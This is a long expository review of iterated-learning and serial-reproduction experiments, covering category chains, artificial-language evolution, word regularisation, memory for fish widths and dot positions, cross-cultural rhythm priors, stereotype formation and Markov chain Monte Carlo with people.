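Psychologists disagree about what people store when they learn a category. According to prototype theories, they store a typical member and compare new objects with it, which suits categories that form one compact group. According to exemplar theories, they store the individual members and compare new objects with all of them, so a category can consist of several scattered groups. Researchers usually train people on some examples and check which theory better predicts how they sort new objects. A chain provides a different test, because learners who prefer compact groups should gradually turn a scattered category into a compact one.

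Canini (2011), in *Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Categorization*, describes a category-learning experiment carried out with Griffiths, Vanpaemel and Kalish. It had 1,440 participants in 96 chains of 15 and used four sets of 64 shapes. One set consisted of circles with a radius drawn in, which varied in diameter and in the angle of the radius. Another consisted of rectangles of different widths and heights, and the other two of blobs that differed in ways people can't easily name. Participants practised sorting 32 of the shapes into two categories until they got at least 22 right, then sorted all 64 without feedback. The next person in the chain learned from those answers. The categories taught to the first person in each chain ranged from two divided by a single straight boundary to ones made of separate patches.

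Most circle chains ended at a simple boundary that depended on the diameter alone or on the angle alone. People sorted the rectangles either into tall and wide or into nearly square and elongated. The blob categories were less tidy. Canini used a statistical clustering method to count the compact groups in each category, and found an average of 1.6 for the circles, 2.6 for the rectangles, and 3.4 and 4.9 for the two sets of blobs. Within each set, chains with different seeds ended up with similar numbers of groups.

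A pure prototype theory allows one group per category, and a pure exemplar theory sets no limit on the number of groups. Canini takes the variation between materials as a sign that neither theory works for all of them, and favours models that can adjust the number of groups. *Discovering Inductive Biases in Categorization through Iterated Learning* (2011) directly compares human chains with both kinds of model and reports that neither fully reproduced the human results.

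The circles support this conclusion better than the blobs do. If people assign labels more or less by guessing, a clustering method will also find many small groups, so a high count need not mean that people favour complicated categories. Canini acknowledges that people may have only weak biases about the more irregular blobs, or may have paid attention to features other than the ones the researchers varied. The researchers also replaced 445 participants who had put more than twice as many shapes into one category as into the other, to stop chains from ending with everything in a single category. As a result, the chains can't show whether people favour categories of unequal size.

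### One person or many

Within-person chains need far fewer participants. The bar experiment needed nine people for each chain, while one participant in the amoeba experiment produced six chains of ten rounds. Participants also don't have to wait for each other's answers, and researchers can look at each person separately.

Chains within a single person also satisfy the theorem's requirement that all learners share a prior, as long as that person's prior doesn't change during the session. A chain of different people may well break that requirement. When it does, the most biased learners have too much influence, and according to *When extremists win*, the outcome can reflect neither any individual nor the group's average.

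When one person produces a whole chain, the researcher has to assume that they answer each question as if they had never seen the earlier ones. Someone who remembers an answer may repeat it to be consistent, or change it out of boredom. People also get practice and grow tired as the session goes on. The amoeba experiment was fairly well protected from these problems, because the examples and options were always on the screen and the trials of the six chains were mixed together. Most tasks involve more learning, and in those tasks chains within one person can give different results from chains across people.

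*The evolution of category systems within and between learners* (Ferdinand and Perfors, 2020) compared chains that passed from person to person with chains in which one person repeatedly learned from their own answers. Participants learned which of two made-up names went with each of ten seashells, shaded from dark to light grey. The first lesson in each chain paired names with shells at random. After 30 training trials, the learner named all ten shells without feedback, and those names became the next lesson, either for a new person or for the same one. A chain stopped when two rounds in a row produced identical names, and single-person chains ran for at most eight rounds. The simplest way to use both names is to split the shells at one boundary, with one name for the dark shells and the other for the light ones.

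Chains of different people ended with simpler naming systems than single-person chains did. Among those that settled within eight rounds, 6 of 40 ended with two or more boundaries, compared with 35 of 79 single-person chains. When Ferdinand and Perfors repeated the experiment with colours from blue to purple, the figures were 1 of 42 and 17 of 74. In both experiments, single-person chains also passed through more of the 1,024 possible naming systems, about 19 per cent compared with 9 per cent. There were twice as many single-person chains, which exaggerates this difference. After a correction for sample size, the difference was clear in the first experiment and borderline in the second.

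Ferdinand and Perfors attribute the result to differences between people. A naming system survives only if everyone in the chain can learn it, and simple systems are the ones most people have in common. They suggest that the earlier category experiment did not show this effect because participants chose from a few categories on the screen, so they could choose a category that would never have occurred to them as easily as any other.

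Memory could produce the same result, and Ferdinand and Perfors list it among the differences they have yet to separate. People who have just named ten shells can repeat the names even if they follow no simple rule, which ends the chain under the stopping rule. *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission* describes a similar pattern in sequences that people had to copy. Single participants reproduced the sequences more accurately, and their sequences became more varied, while sequences passed between people became more structured.

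Habits of recall matter too. Badham, Atkin and Castro (2019), in *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall*, asked participants to reproduce grids of black and white squares from memory and found that the errors resembled one another. Some recall habits may be peculiar to one person. Such a habit would act in the same direction at every step of a within-person chain and accumulate as a shared bias would, but in a chain of different people these individual habits should largely cancel out, provided none is extreme.

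Researchers can check a within-person chain for memory effects by giving each participant several chains with different seeds, as in the amoeba experiment. The chains will become similar if the person's expectations determine the outcome, but will remain different if the person is repeating remembered answers.

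## How do small biases reshape an artificial language over generations?

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, let participants type whatever words they liked, whereas participants in the category experiments sorted objects or picked from a list. The language had words for 27 pictures, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. The first person in each chain received random strings of syllables, so the word for one blue object gave no clue to the word for another. Each participant studied the words for about half of the pictures, then typed words for all 27. Their answers, including guesses, became the language that the next person learned. Each of the two experiments had four chains of ten people.

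Researchers usually measure how easy such a language is to learn by comparing each participant's words with the previous participant's. They count how many letters they must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other, then divide by the length of the longer word. Changing "tuge" to "tuga", for example, scores 0.25. The average over all the pictures is the transmission error, which is low when a language is easy to learn.

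To measure structure, researchers compare how different the pictures in every pair are with how different their words are. In a structured language, similar pictures have similar words, so the two differences are correlated. The researchers then use a computer to shuffle the words among the pictures many times to see how strong a correlation would arise by chance.

In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn and more structured by losing words. National Geographic's *Language evolution witnessed in lab experiments* describes one chain in which "tuge" had come to mean anything moving horizontally by the fourth generation, and "poi" anything bouncing by the sixth. Spiralling objects ended up with three words, one for each shape. People could name objects they had never seen, because they only had to notice how the object moved and sometimes its shape. Capone (2026), in *Learning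 a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, reanalysed the data and found that the 27 original words had fallen to between two and five in every chain.

In the second experiment, Kirby, Cornish and Smith removed duplicate words before teaching the language to the next person. If someone had called all nine bouncing objects "poi", only one of those objects could appear with that name in the next lesson. A word could therefore no longer persist by covering a whole class of objects, and the languages developed words with meaningful parts. In one language, words for blue objects began with "l-" and words for spiralling objects ended in "-pilu", so a learner could work out much of the word for a blue spiralling object without having seen it. Kirby and colleagues present this system, which nobody had set out to design, as evidence that cultural transmission can produce the appearance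 of design.

The filter didn't make the languages fully expressive. By Capone's count, the last generation used an average of 0.59 different words per picture with the filter, or about 16 words for 27 pictures, and 0.14 without it. The difference is clear, but its size is uncertain because there were so few chains (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: 0.17 to 0.74).

Beckner, Pierrehumbert and Hay (2017) also reanalysed the original data, and found that compositional structure first rose and then seemed to fall. They attributed the fall to chance, as there were only four chains, and ran 24 new ones online. Kenny Smith, one of the original experimenters, summarises the replication in *Friday reading, iterated learning*. The new pictures showed objects of three shapes and three colours in groups of one, two or three. Participants again learned from a subset, and the experimenters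 again filtered out ambiguous words. Compositional structure developed as before, with separate parts of a word standing for shape and number, for example. According to the University of Oxford's *creativity and cooperation in the dynamics of the lexicon*, people expected the part of a word that stood for shape to be the most consistent, and this preference grew stronger down the chains. The pictures themselves did not dictate this bias towards shape.

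### Learning and communication

The filter was an artificial substitute for the misunderstandings that ambiguous words cause in ordinary speech. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) replaced the filter with real communication. Pairs of participants learned words for a set of pictures and then used them to tell each other which picture they meant. In some runs, a new pair learned from the words of the previous pair. In others, the same pair continued throughout. Words with meaningful parts developed only in the runs with new learners. Pairs who stayed together had words that distinguished the pictures but had no systematic parts.

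We can see why by comparing what speakers have to remember to name the 27 moving objects in three kinds of language. A language with one word for everything, which Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues call degenerate, leaves only that word to remember but distinguishes nothing. A language of 27 unrelated words distinguishes every object, but speakers have to remember all 27. A language with one part for each shape, colour and motion also distinguishes every object, and speakers only have to remember nine parts and a rule for their order. Learners tend to lose words they can't remember or work out, so learning alone favours the one-word language. Partners who need to understand each other will keep distinctions, and two people who have practised long enough can manage with 27 unrelated words. Only the language built from parts suits both new learners and people who need to communicate.

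Learning and communication can sometimes favour the same categories. *Convexity and expressivity in the simplicity–informativeness tradeoff* (Carr, Smith and colleagues, 2019) discusses an experiment by Carstensen and others which suggested that chains can produce informative categories without communication. One possible reason is that a word covering a compact group of similar things is easy to learn and also tells a listener roughly what to expect. Such a word would spread through learning alone, and an experimenter could mistake its usefulness for an effect of communication.

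The participants' words may also have simply copied the design of the 27 pictures, which the experimenters had divided by shape, colour and motion. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, therefore used random triangles, which have no obvious categories, and gave every generation new ones. When people simply passed the language on, 48 different words shrank to six or seven in three chains, and in the fourth people called every triangle "mika". People had thus created categories that the experimenters had not supplied. Filtering out duplicate words did not produce words with meaningful parts this time, but having participants communicate did, although the parts did not combine as simply as "l-" and "-pilu". The filter's success in 2008 may therefore have depended on the pictures' ready-made categories.

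### When two words compete

A language can also become more orderly by losing unpredictable variation, a process called regularisation. Smith and colleagues point out that speakers rarely alternate between two forms at random. Glaswegians, for instance, pronounce the end of "cat" in two ways, but the choice depends on the next sound, the formality of the conversation and the speaker's age and class. Children often regularise what they hear in a single experiment, while adults in simple tasks tend to reproduce the proportions they were taught.

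Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, taught 30 students names for six objects. Students saw each object ten times, each time with one of two words, in ratios from 10:0 to 5:5. They then chose between the two words ten times per object. When they had heard the rarer word one, two, three, four or five times, they used it 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times on average, so they seemed to copy the ratios faithfully. Only six students used a single word for each object throughout. But when the same task was run in ten chains of five people, every participant in the fourth generation used just one word per object.

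The researchers explain this with a model in which a learner estimates θ, the probability that a speaker will choose the first of the two words. The learner's prior is a Beta distribution,

p(θ) ∝ θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(a−1),

where *a* is adjustable. If *a* is above 1, the learner expects both words to be about equally common. If it is 1, every proportion is equally probable beforehand. If it is below 1, the learner expects one word to dominate, without knowing which. After hearing the first word x times out of N, the learner has a posterior for θ with the mean

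(x + a) / (N + 2a).

The learner draws a value of θ from the posterior and uses it to produce N words for the next person. The value of *a* that best fitted the word chains was 0.026. The table compares this learner with one with a flat prior and one whose prior comes from a coin experiment.

| Learner | a | Average uses of a word heard 3 times in 10 | Chance that a word heard 0 times in 10 stays unused |
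|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the word chains | 0.026 | 3.0 | 98% |
| Flat prior | 1 | 3.3 | 52% |
| Fitted to the coin chains | 4.38 | 3.9 | 12% |

The average answers of the first two learners differ by only a third of a word, so an experimenter who looked at single lessons could easily miss the bias. In a chain, the count also changes by chance from one generation to the next, because each person produces only ten words. For the first learner, a word heard three times in ten has a 9 per cent chance of disappearing at the next step, and a word heard once in ten has a 47 per cent chance. Once a word is gone, it hardly ever returns, whereas with a flat prior it would return about half the time. In the long run, 93 per cent of objects in the first learner's chain would have only one word in use. The bias therefore works mainly by making accidental losses permanent. Reali and Griffiths note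 that if learners always adopt the mean of the posterior, the model is mathematically the same as a standard model of genetic drift, the random rise and fall of gene variants in a population.

The coin experiment showed that chains don't always remove variation. The first person in each chain saw ten tosses, nine of which came up the same way because the experimenter secretly switched to a coin with two heads or two tails. They then predicted ten more, and their predictions became the tosses for the next person. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved towards an even split. In the tenth, the first participant predicted ten tails and the rest also made extreme predictions, perhaps because they had concluded that the coin was biased.

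Reali and Griffiths found that learners who sample from the posterior fit the word chains better than learners who always adopt its mean. But even the sampling model regularises too slowly. Under it, at least 45 per cent of objects starting with five uses of each word should still have both words after four generations. All ten such objects, one in each chain, had lost a word by then. Lowering *a* further would not help, because the rate of regularisation barely changes as *a* approaches zero. Individual participants must have been removing more variation than their average answers suggest.

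### Two biases over one generation and many

Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, found direct evidence of this when they repeated the single-generation experiment online. They measured variation by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the proportion of uses that each word gets. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, a split of nine to one 0.47 bits, and a single word 0. The average use of the commoner word did not change, but participants removed 53 per cent of the variation. Some had settled on the commoner word and others on the rarer one, so the shifts cancelled out in the average. In this task, at least, what looked like a weak bias was a fairly strong one.

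Reali and Griffiths had compared six objects with one coin, so their coin task was also easier to remember. Ferdinand and colleagues separated the two differences by having people learn either the words for objects or the colours of marbles drawn from containers, with one or six of them to keep track of. Altogether, 512 people took part. From the answers to each starting proportion, the researchers estimated the chance of moving from any proportion to any other, and calculated where a long chain would settle. The average starting variation was 0.67 bits. The results, in bits, were:

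| Task | Lost in one generation | Left after one generation | Left in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Marbles, six containers | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Words, one object | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Words, six objects | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

People lose a little over a quarter of the variation in one generation both when they learn about six containers of marbles, which adds a burden on memory, and when they learn two words for one object, which adds a linguistic setting. In the long run, though, the chain with words has a single word in use about 80 per cent of the time, while the chain with marbles has a single colour only about 40 per cent of the time. People learning one object's name rarely went back to using two words after hearing only one, whereas people with six containers more often brought back a second colour. The average loss after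 one generation doesn't reveal this difference.

Ferdinand and colleagues calculated these long-run figures without running any chains. Nobody learning a single object ever chose a word they had not heard, so the estimated chance of a lost word returning comes from a small probability that the researchers added to every possible change. If people would never bring a lost word back, the long-run variation for that task would be zero, and the contrast with the marbles would be larger. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than the exact figure.

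The same experiment complicates the idea that chains reveal people's expectations. After choosing their words, participants used a slider to estimate how often they had seen each one. Their estimates were no more regular than what they had seen, but their own choices were more regular. Participants seem to have noticed the variation but reproduced only some of it. If so, a chain can end in a regular language even if nobody believes that the language is regular. What people think the task requires also matters. In an experiment by Perfors, which Smith and colleagues describe, adults heard the most common form about 60 per cent of the time and used it at about that rate. Others, whom Perfors asked to match the answers of a participant they could not contact, used it about 80 per cent of the time.

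### Variation that becomes predictable

Two competing forms can both survive if they come to be used with different words. Smith and Wonnacott (2010) taught people a small language in which plural nouns unpredictably took either "fip" or "tay". Most participants' answers were statistically indistinguishable from copying the proportions of the two markers. After five generations, some chains had lost one marker, but the most common outcome was a language in which some animal nouns always took "fip" and others always took "tay". The overall entropy of the markers could therefore stay high while their entropy for any given noun fell towards zero.

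Small accidents started this process. A participant trying to copy the mixture might use "fip" slightly too often for giraffes, and the next would treat that as a tendency and exaggerate it. Smith and colleagues reasoned that the accidents of several teachers should partly cancel out. They repeated the experiment with ten chains of five people and ten more chains with two people in each generation, pooling each pair's answers to teach the next pair. The link between noun and marker developed more slowly in the chains of pairs. In simulations with ten people per generation, the original mixture was still largely intact after five generations.

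A child learns from many speakers, so chains with one teacher per learner probably overstate how quickly a bias can reshape a real language. Having several teachers slows the change, but learners could avoid this by modelling their speech on just one of them. In half of the two-person chains, learners were shown which of two cartoon aliens had said each sentence, which made this possible, but the added information made no difference.

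### Participants who already speak a language

Everyone in these experiments already spoke at least one language. English speakers are used to prefixes and plural endings, and might have added them to an artificial language because the experimenter had called it a language. *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission* raises this objection and uses a task without words, taken from an earlier experiment based on the electronic toy Simon. Four coloured lights produce a sequence of twelve flashes, and the participant immediately tries to tap out the same sequence. The first person copies 60 random sequences, and each later person copies the previous person's attempts.

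In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, Arnon and Kirby (2024) reanalysed six such chains of ten people. Copying became more accurate over the generations, so they looked for recurring parts that might have made the sequences easier to copy. They used a cue that helps infants find words in speech. In "pretty baby", many more sounds can follow "pretty" than "pre", and this drop in predictability marks the end of the word. Arnon and Kirby calculated how probable each colour was given the two before it, and divided the sequence wherever that probability fell below 0.425 times the previous one. They chose this threshold because only 5 per cent of the changes in the random sequences were as steep.

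The parts found in the colour sequences grew shorter over the generations, and the colours within them became easier to predict. A few parts also became very common, until the most frequent appeared five to ten times as often as the least frequent. Word frequencies in natural languages are similarly skewed. The sequences had no meanings, so the participants could not have created these parts to express anything.

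Arnon and Kirby argue that uneven frequencies are both a cause and an effect of easier learning. They found that the more uneven the frequencies in a set, the fewer errors people made in copying it, with a correlation of 0.52. But the frequencies grew more uneven and the errors fewer along the same chains, so the correlation could come from some other change over the generations, such as the sequences becoming simpler.

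In *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission*, sequences also gained some structure when one person repeatedly copied their own, so repetition alone explains part of the effect. By the tenth generation, a program that searches for patterns within patterns typically found two levels in sequences passed between people, but only one in sequences from people working alone.

Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, found similar results with a harder memory test and attribute them to people's habit of remembering sequences in chunks. *The language faculty that wasn't* describes the procedure. Participants studied 15 strings of consonants and then had to recall all of them. Before passing the strings to the next participant, the experimenters swapped the letters for others while keeping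 the pattern. This kept the influence of familiar acronyms or the keyboard layout from building up along the chain.

These tasks weaken the objection but don't remove it, since people can silently say "red, yellow, red" as the lights flash. Ferdinand and colleagues raise the same problem about their marbles. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* reports that systematic structure also developed in chains of baboons, which have no language to borrow from, so structure of a general kind evidently doesn't require one. But neither the baboons nor the people copying lights had anything to express, so their chains can't show whether learners without a language would invent meaningful word parts, such as "l-" for blue.

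## What do chains show about memory, perception and stereotypes?

Tapping out a sequence of lights one has just seen involves memory as much as learning. Bartlett believed that people rebuild a memory from what they already know. Xu and Griffiths (2010) expressed this idea mathematically in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*. They assume that people keep only a noisy trace of what they saw and infer from it what was probably there. Inferring a rule from a teacher's answers is the same kind of problem, so the theorem about Bayesian learners also applies to memory, and experimenters can use serial reproduction to measure what people expect.

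### A weighted average

Suppose people have to remember the width of a fish. From experience, they expect widths to follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Their trace of any one fish, x, is off by a random error with standard deviation σₓ. Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of the true width as

λx + (1 − λ)μ₀, where λ = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/σ₀²).

This is a weighted average of the trace and the prior mean. People should rely more on the mean when the trace is poor, or when the fish they have seen were similar in size.

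Let the mean be 4 cm, σ₀ 1 cm and σₓ 0.5 cm, so that λ is 0.8. A person who sees a 5 cm fish will remember it, on average, as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 cm. The next person sees a 4.8 cm fish and remembers 4.64 cm, and the third remembers 4.51 cm. Each answer is a fifth closer to the mean than the one before, so the tenth is about 4.11 cm.

The pull towards the mean makes individual answers more accurate, even though it looks like a fault in memory. With these figures, the average squared error is 0.20 for the weighted estimate and 0.25 for the trace alone. Huttenlocher and colleagues made this argument in 2000 and found the predicted pull when people reproduced the widths of fish once each.

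Whether people sample or maximise matters less here than it did for learners choosing between two hypotheses. If people store either the best estimate or a random draw from the posterior, their memories are pulled towards the mean by the same fraction on average, so both kinds of chain centre on μ₀ and differ only in spread. In the example, the prior has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The standard deviation of settled chains is 1.12 cm if people sample and reproduce their memory inexactly, 0.75 cm if they sample and reproduce it exactly, and 0.83 cm if they store the best estimate and reproduce it inexactly. Xu and Griffiths concede that experimental data can't distinguish these versions, so the centre of a settled chain is a safer guide to people's expectations than its spread.

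The spread of responses a chain settles into also depends on where the model places the noise. Xu and Griffiths treat the fish on the screen as noisy evidence about a true width, and chains of their samplers settle at the prior predictive distribution, which is wider than the prior. Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021), in *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, treat the displayed stimulus as the truth and place the noise inside the observer. They prove that chains of such samplers settle at the prior.

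### The fish farm

Xu and Griffiths tested their model on students, who first learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish. The farmed fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. In the memory task, each student saw a fish for half a second, then adjusted another fish to match it. The first student in each group reproduced 120 widths spread evenly between 2.63 and 5.75 cm, and each later student reproduced the previous student's answers. The first students' answers averaged 4.2 cm in both groups. By the 18th student, the average had fallen to 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrow fish and 3.68 cm in the group trained on wide ones.

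The difference is in the predicted direction, but all 120 fish in a group passed through the same 18 students, so one or two unusual students could have shifted every chain. Within-person chains provide better evidence because each participant is an independent case. Later answers in these chains averaged 3.32 cm for the 21 people trained on narrow fish and 4.01 cm for the 19 trained on wide fish.

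In both experiments, the fish ended up narrower than the training fish. Xu and Griffiths suspected that students already expected fish to be narrow, so they ran within-person chains without any training. Chains that began at 5.76 cm fell by an average of 2.21 cm, and chains that began at 2.63 cm rose by 0.91 cm, so both ended at about 3.5 cm. Xu and Griffiths conclude that the trained students combined this existing expectation with what they learned about the farm. That would explain the results for wide fish, but not those for narrow fish. Combining an expectation of 3.5 cm with a training average of 3.66 cm should give a width between the two, but the narrow-fish chains ended at 3.32 and 3.20 cm.

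Students may also have tended to set the fish slightly too narrow. In a chain, a constant error like this builds up until the pull towards the mean balances it. With λ at 0.8, the chain settles at a distance from the mean of five times the error, so if people made every fish 0.05 cm too narrow, the chain would end 0.25 cm below the width they expect. The end of a chain can therefore reflect how people respond as well as what they expect.

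Xu and Griffiths also trained people on red fish and blue fish that differed in average width, then ran chains with grey fish, which could have been either kind. For 18 of 34 people, two clusters described the later answers significantly better than one. Chains can therefore sometimes show that a prior has two peaks.

### Dots in pictures

Langlois and colleagues used chains to map biases that participants already had. Their 85 online experiments, with 9,202 people in all, mostly tested memory for the position of a dot. A participant saw a picture with a dot on it for one second. After another second, the picture reappeared without the dot, in a slightly different place on the screen, and the participant marked where in the picture the dot had been. The next participant saw the dot in the marked position. A typical picture had nearly 500 chains of 20 people, and each chain began with the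 dot in a random position.

After one reproduction from memory, the dots still looked randomly scattered. By the end of the chain, they had gathered in a few places, such as the edges and corners of a triangle. The centres of objects predicted the results poorly, with an average correlation of 0.22, although earlier researchers had proposed that people remember positions as closer to those centres. On a picture of a face with one half erased, dots gathered where the missing eye would have been, so people were not simply responding to visible lines and contrasts.

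Langlois and colleagues propose that people record positions more precisely near landmarks. The alternative, that people believe dots tend to appear near corners, seems unlikely. An older theory holds that memory is equally noisy everywhere and that landmarks pull nearby dots together, which should make small shifts near a landmark harder to notice. To test this, other participants saw a dot twice and judged whether it had moved by six pixels. They were more accurate near landmarks. For the photographs, their accuracy correlated closely with the density of dots at the end of the chains (0.82 on average, after correction for measurement noise).

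This finding makes it harder to use chains to measure bias in memory. If errors are smaller near a corner, dots that move at random will collect there because they leave in small steps, even if memory isn't biased towards the corner. The final positions alone can't rule out this explanation, but the individual errors can. Dots that started close together moved in almost the same direction, within 12 degrees, 2.8 times as often as expected by chance. Memory is therefore biased towards landmarks, and the density of dots at the end of a chain reflects both this bias and the greater precision of memory near landmarks.

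### Rhythms in 15 countries

If a bias comes from how human perception works, chains in different cultures should end in the same place. Jacoby and McDermott (2017), in *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction*, introduced a task that needs few instructions and so works almost anywhere. A listener hears a repeating cycle of three clicks, with random intervals between them, and taps along. The computer then plays the listener's taps back as the next rhythm. Rhythms reproduced by people in the United States drifted towards ratios of small whole numbers, such as 1:1:2, where the third interval is twice as long as each of the others. Those reproduced by the Tsimane', an Indigenous people in the Bolivian Amazon, also ended at small whole-number ratios. According to MIT News, the Tsimane' favoured different ratios, which fitted the few existing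 records of their music.

Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, repeated the experiment with 39 groups in 15 countries, using a cycle of two seconds and five rounds of tapping. The rhythms could have stayed evenly spread over all the possibilities. Instead, in every group they clustered around ratios of small whole numbers, and on average 70 per cent of the final rhythms fell within a third of the possible range. Some of the clusters appeared everywhere, while others were prominent only in certain places:

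| Ratio | Intervals in milliseconds | Where the rhythm was prominent |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 667, 667, 667 | Every group |
| 1:1:2 | 500, 500, 1,000 | Every group |
| 3:3:2 | 750, 750, 500 | Musicians and dancers in African and Afro-diasporic traditions |
| 2:2:3 | 571, 571, 857 | Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana |
| 7:2:3 | 1,167, 333, 500 | Groups in Mali |

The local rhythms match local music. The preference for 3:3:2 was strongest among dancers from the Malian village of Sagele, and 46 per cent of the excerpts recorded from their repertoire feature that rhythm prominently. Malian drummers' chains ended near 7:2:3, and when the drummers heard that rhythm, they identified it as Maraka, a popular dance. Language is a less likely explanation than music, because Malian students speak almost the same languages as the drummers and dancers but showed a much weaker preference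 for 3:3:2.

University students and online participants in different countries resembled one another and students in the United States more than other groups did. They also reported listening to more similar music. If Jacoby and colleagues had tested only these easily recruited groups, they would have missed much of the variation and might have mistaken the influence of globalised music for a universal feature of the mind.

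The preference for small whole-number ratios in all 39 groups need not be inborn either. Jacoby and colleagues allow that listeners may learn these ratios from the music around them, and that music may contain them for other reasons, such as the regular way bodies move. *Why Do Durations in Musical Rhythms Conform to Small Integer Ratios?* tries to derive the preference from general principles of perception that don't refer to whole numbers.

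Tapping habits could also build up along a chain, as a habit of drawing narrow fish would. But musicians tap much more precisely than non-musicians, and the two groups ended at similar rhythms when they had heard similar music. In the earlier study, Americans who repeated a syllable instead of tapping produced similar results, whereas imitating spoken phrases led to a completely different pattern. Finger movements therefore seem to have little effect on the results, although Jacoby and colleagues don't rule out that the way the brain plans regular movements of any kind influences them.

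### Speech, song and stereotypes

Listeners rely on strong expectations to work out which words they heard. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) gives the example of someone who hears a word slightly closer to "bear" than to "pear" in a sentence about shopping at a farmers' market. The listener should still conclude that the word was probably "pear". Meylan and colleagues passed spoken sentences along chains of people and compared the changes with the predictions of several statistical models of English. Models that represent the grammatical structure of the preceding words, as well as the words themselves, predicted the changes best. Chains are useful for this comparison even if they haven't settled, because each change moves the sentence towards what listeners expect.

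The limits of the voice matter much more in song. Anglada-Tort, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution*, had people in the United States and India sing back melodies that began as random notes. The melodies came to use fewer pitches and smaller steps between notes, both of which are common in music around the world. Small steps are easier to sing accurately, and people can't reproduce notes outside their range, so chains could produce such melodies even if listeners didn't prefer them. Memory and familiar music also shaped the results. When people imitated their own singing, the melodies changed more slowly and remained more varied than when people imitated each other, a pattern similar to that of the seashell names in single-person chains.

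The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists social stereotypes among the kinds of knowledge that people acquire through iterated learning. Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014), in *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, studied how stereotypes might form, with a design much like that of the artificial-language chains. Participants learned the personality traits of invented aliens instead of words for moving objects. The first person in each chain learned traits that had been assigned to the aliens at random. As people passed on what they remembered, the descriptions became simpler, and aliens that looked alike came to share traits. Later participants found the descriptions easier to learn and could apply them to aliens they had never seen.

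A stereotype can therefore arise even if it has no basis in fact and nobody intends to create it, because a rule such as "the blue ones are friendly" is easier to remember than a list of individuals. This explains the existence of stereotypes better than their content. The traits were assigned at random, so memory alone doesn't explain why blue aliens would become friendly rather than hostile. To explain why people attach a particular trait to a real group, researchers would need to look at that group's history and what people already believe about it.

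People also have expectations about who knows whom. In experiments with more than 1,200 people, Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, showed some participants part of the friendships in an imaginary class or workplace and asked them to fill in the rest. Others did the same for borders between neighbourhoods or trails between nature sites. The computer hid a random part of each answer before passing it on. Participants in the social versions tended to assume that two friends of the same person are also friends with each other.

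Researchers usually discard the early part of a chain, which still reflects the seed. Bravo-Hermsdorff instead estimated the prior that best explained all the answers, given what each participant had seen. This uses more of the data, but the estimate depends directly on the assumption that people are Bayesian samplers who share a prior.

### Choosing between two faces

Iterated learning is one of several ways to build a statistical sampling method out of people's answers. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, the participant sees two items and chooses the one that better fits a category. The question might be which of two faces looks more surprised. The chosen face becomes the current one, the computer proposes another, and the participant chooses again. Suppose that people choose the proposed face f′ over the current face f with probability

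P(f′ | e) / [P(f | e) + P(f′ | e)],

where e is the emotion and P(f | e) is how probable the person considers face f as an example of it. If one face is three times as probable as another, the participant should choose it three times in four. A chain that moved only between these two would spend three quarters of its time at the more probable face. With many possible faces, the chain visits each in proportion to its probability, provided the computer is as likely to propose a change as its reverse. The method needs some inconsistency in people's choices. Someone who always chose the better example would bring the chain to a stop at a single favourite face.

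In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, the chain settles at the category distribution, P(f | e), which describes what a person thinks surprised faces look like. This distribution is the likelihood when the person judges a new face. Iterated learning is meant to estimate the prior, P(e), which is how probable the person considers surprise before seeing the face. Somebody may have a clear idea of a surprised face and still think surprise is rare. Bravo-Hermsdorff and others also use "Markov chain Monte Carlo with people" for iterated learning experiments, which can cause confusion.

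To measure a participant's prior over emotions by iterated learning, an experimenter would have to show a new face for whichever emotion the participant had just named. If the experimenter's idea of a surprised face differed from the participant's, the chain could settle at the wrong prior. Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026), in *PriorProbe*, avoid this by having the participant choose the faces as well as the emotions. In some trials the participant picks the face that better fits an emotion, and in others the emotion that better fits the face just picked. A neural network trained to recognise expressions proposes plausible options, so the participant doesn't have to judge many irrelevant faces. The researchers weight the answers to correct for the network's influence.

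Yan and colleagues had 55 people complete 1,000 trials each, and found that their estimated priors over seven emotional categories differed considerably. The same people then labelled 65 new photographs of ambiguous faces. A neural network alone predicted 23.9 per cent of their labels, compared with 14.3 per cent by chance. When the researchers combined its output with each person's prior, they predicted 37.1 per cent, and predictions improved substantially for 49 of the 55 people.

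The researchers deliberately chose photographs that were hard for the network to classify, which left more room for a prior to improve the predictions. Participants also chose between the same emotion words in both parts of the experiment, so someone who tended to answer "neutral" when unsure would seem to have a strong prior for neutral faces. That prior would then predict their later answers well. The improvement therefore shows that the method captures something stable about each person, but it doesn't separate what people expect to see from which answer they favour.

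## Can a chain show what people expect of a quantity they cannot see?

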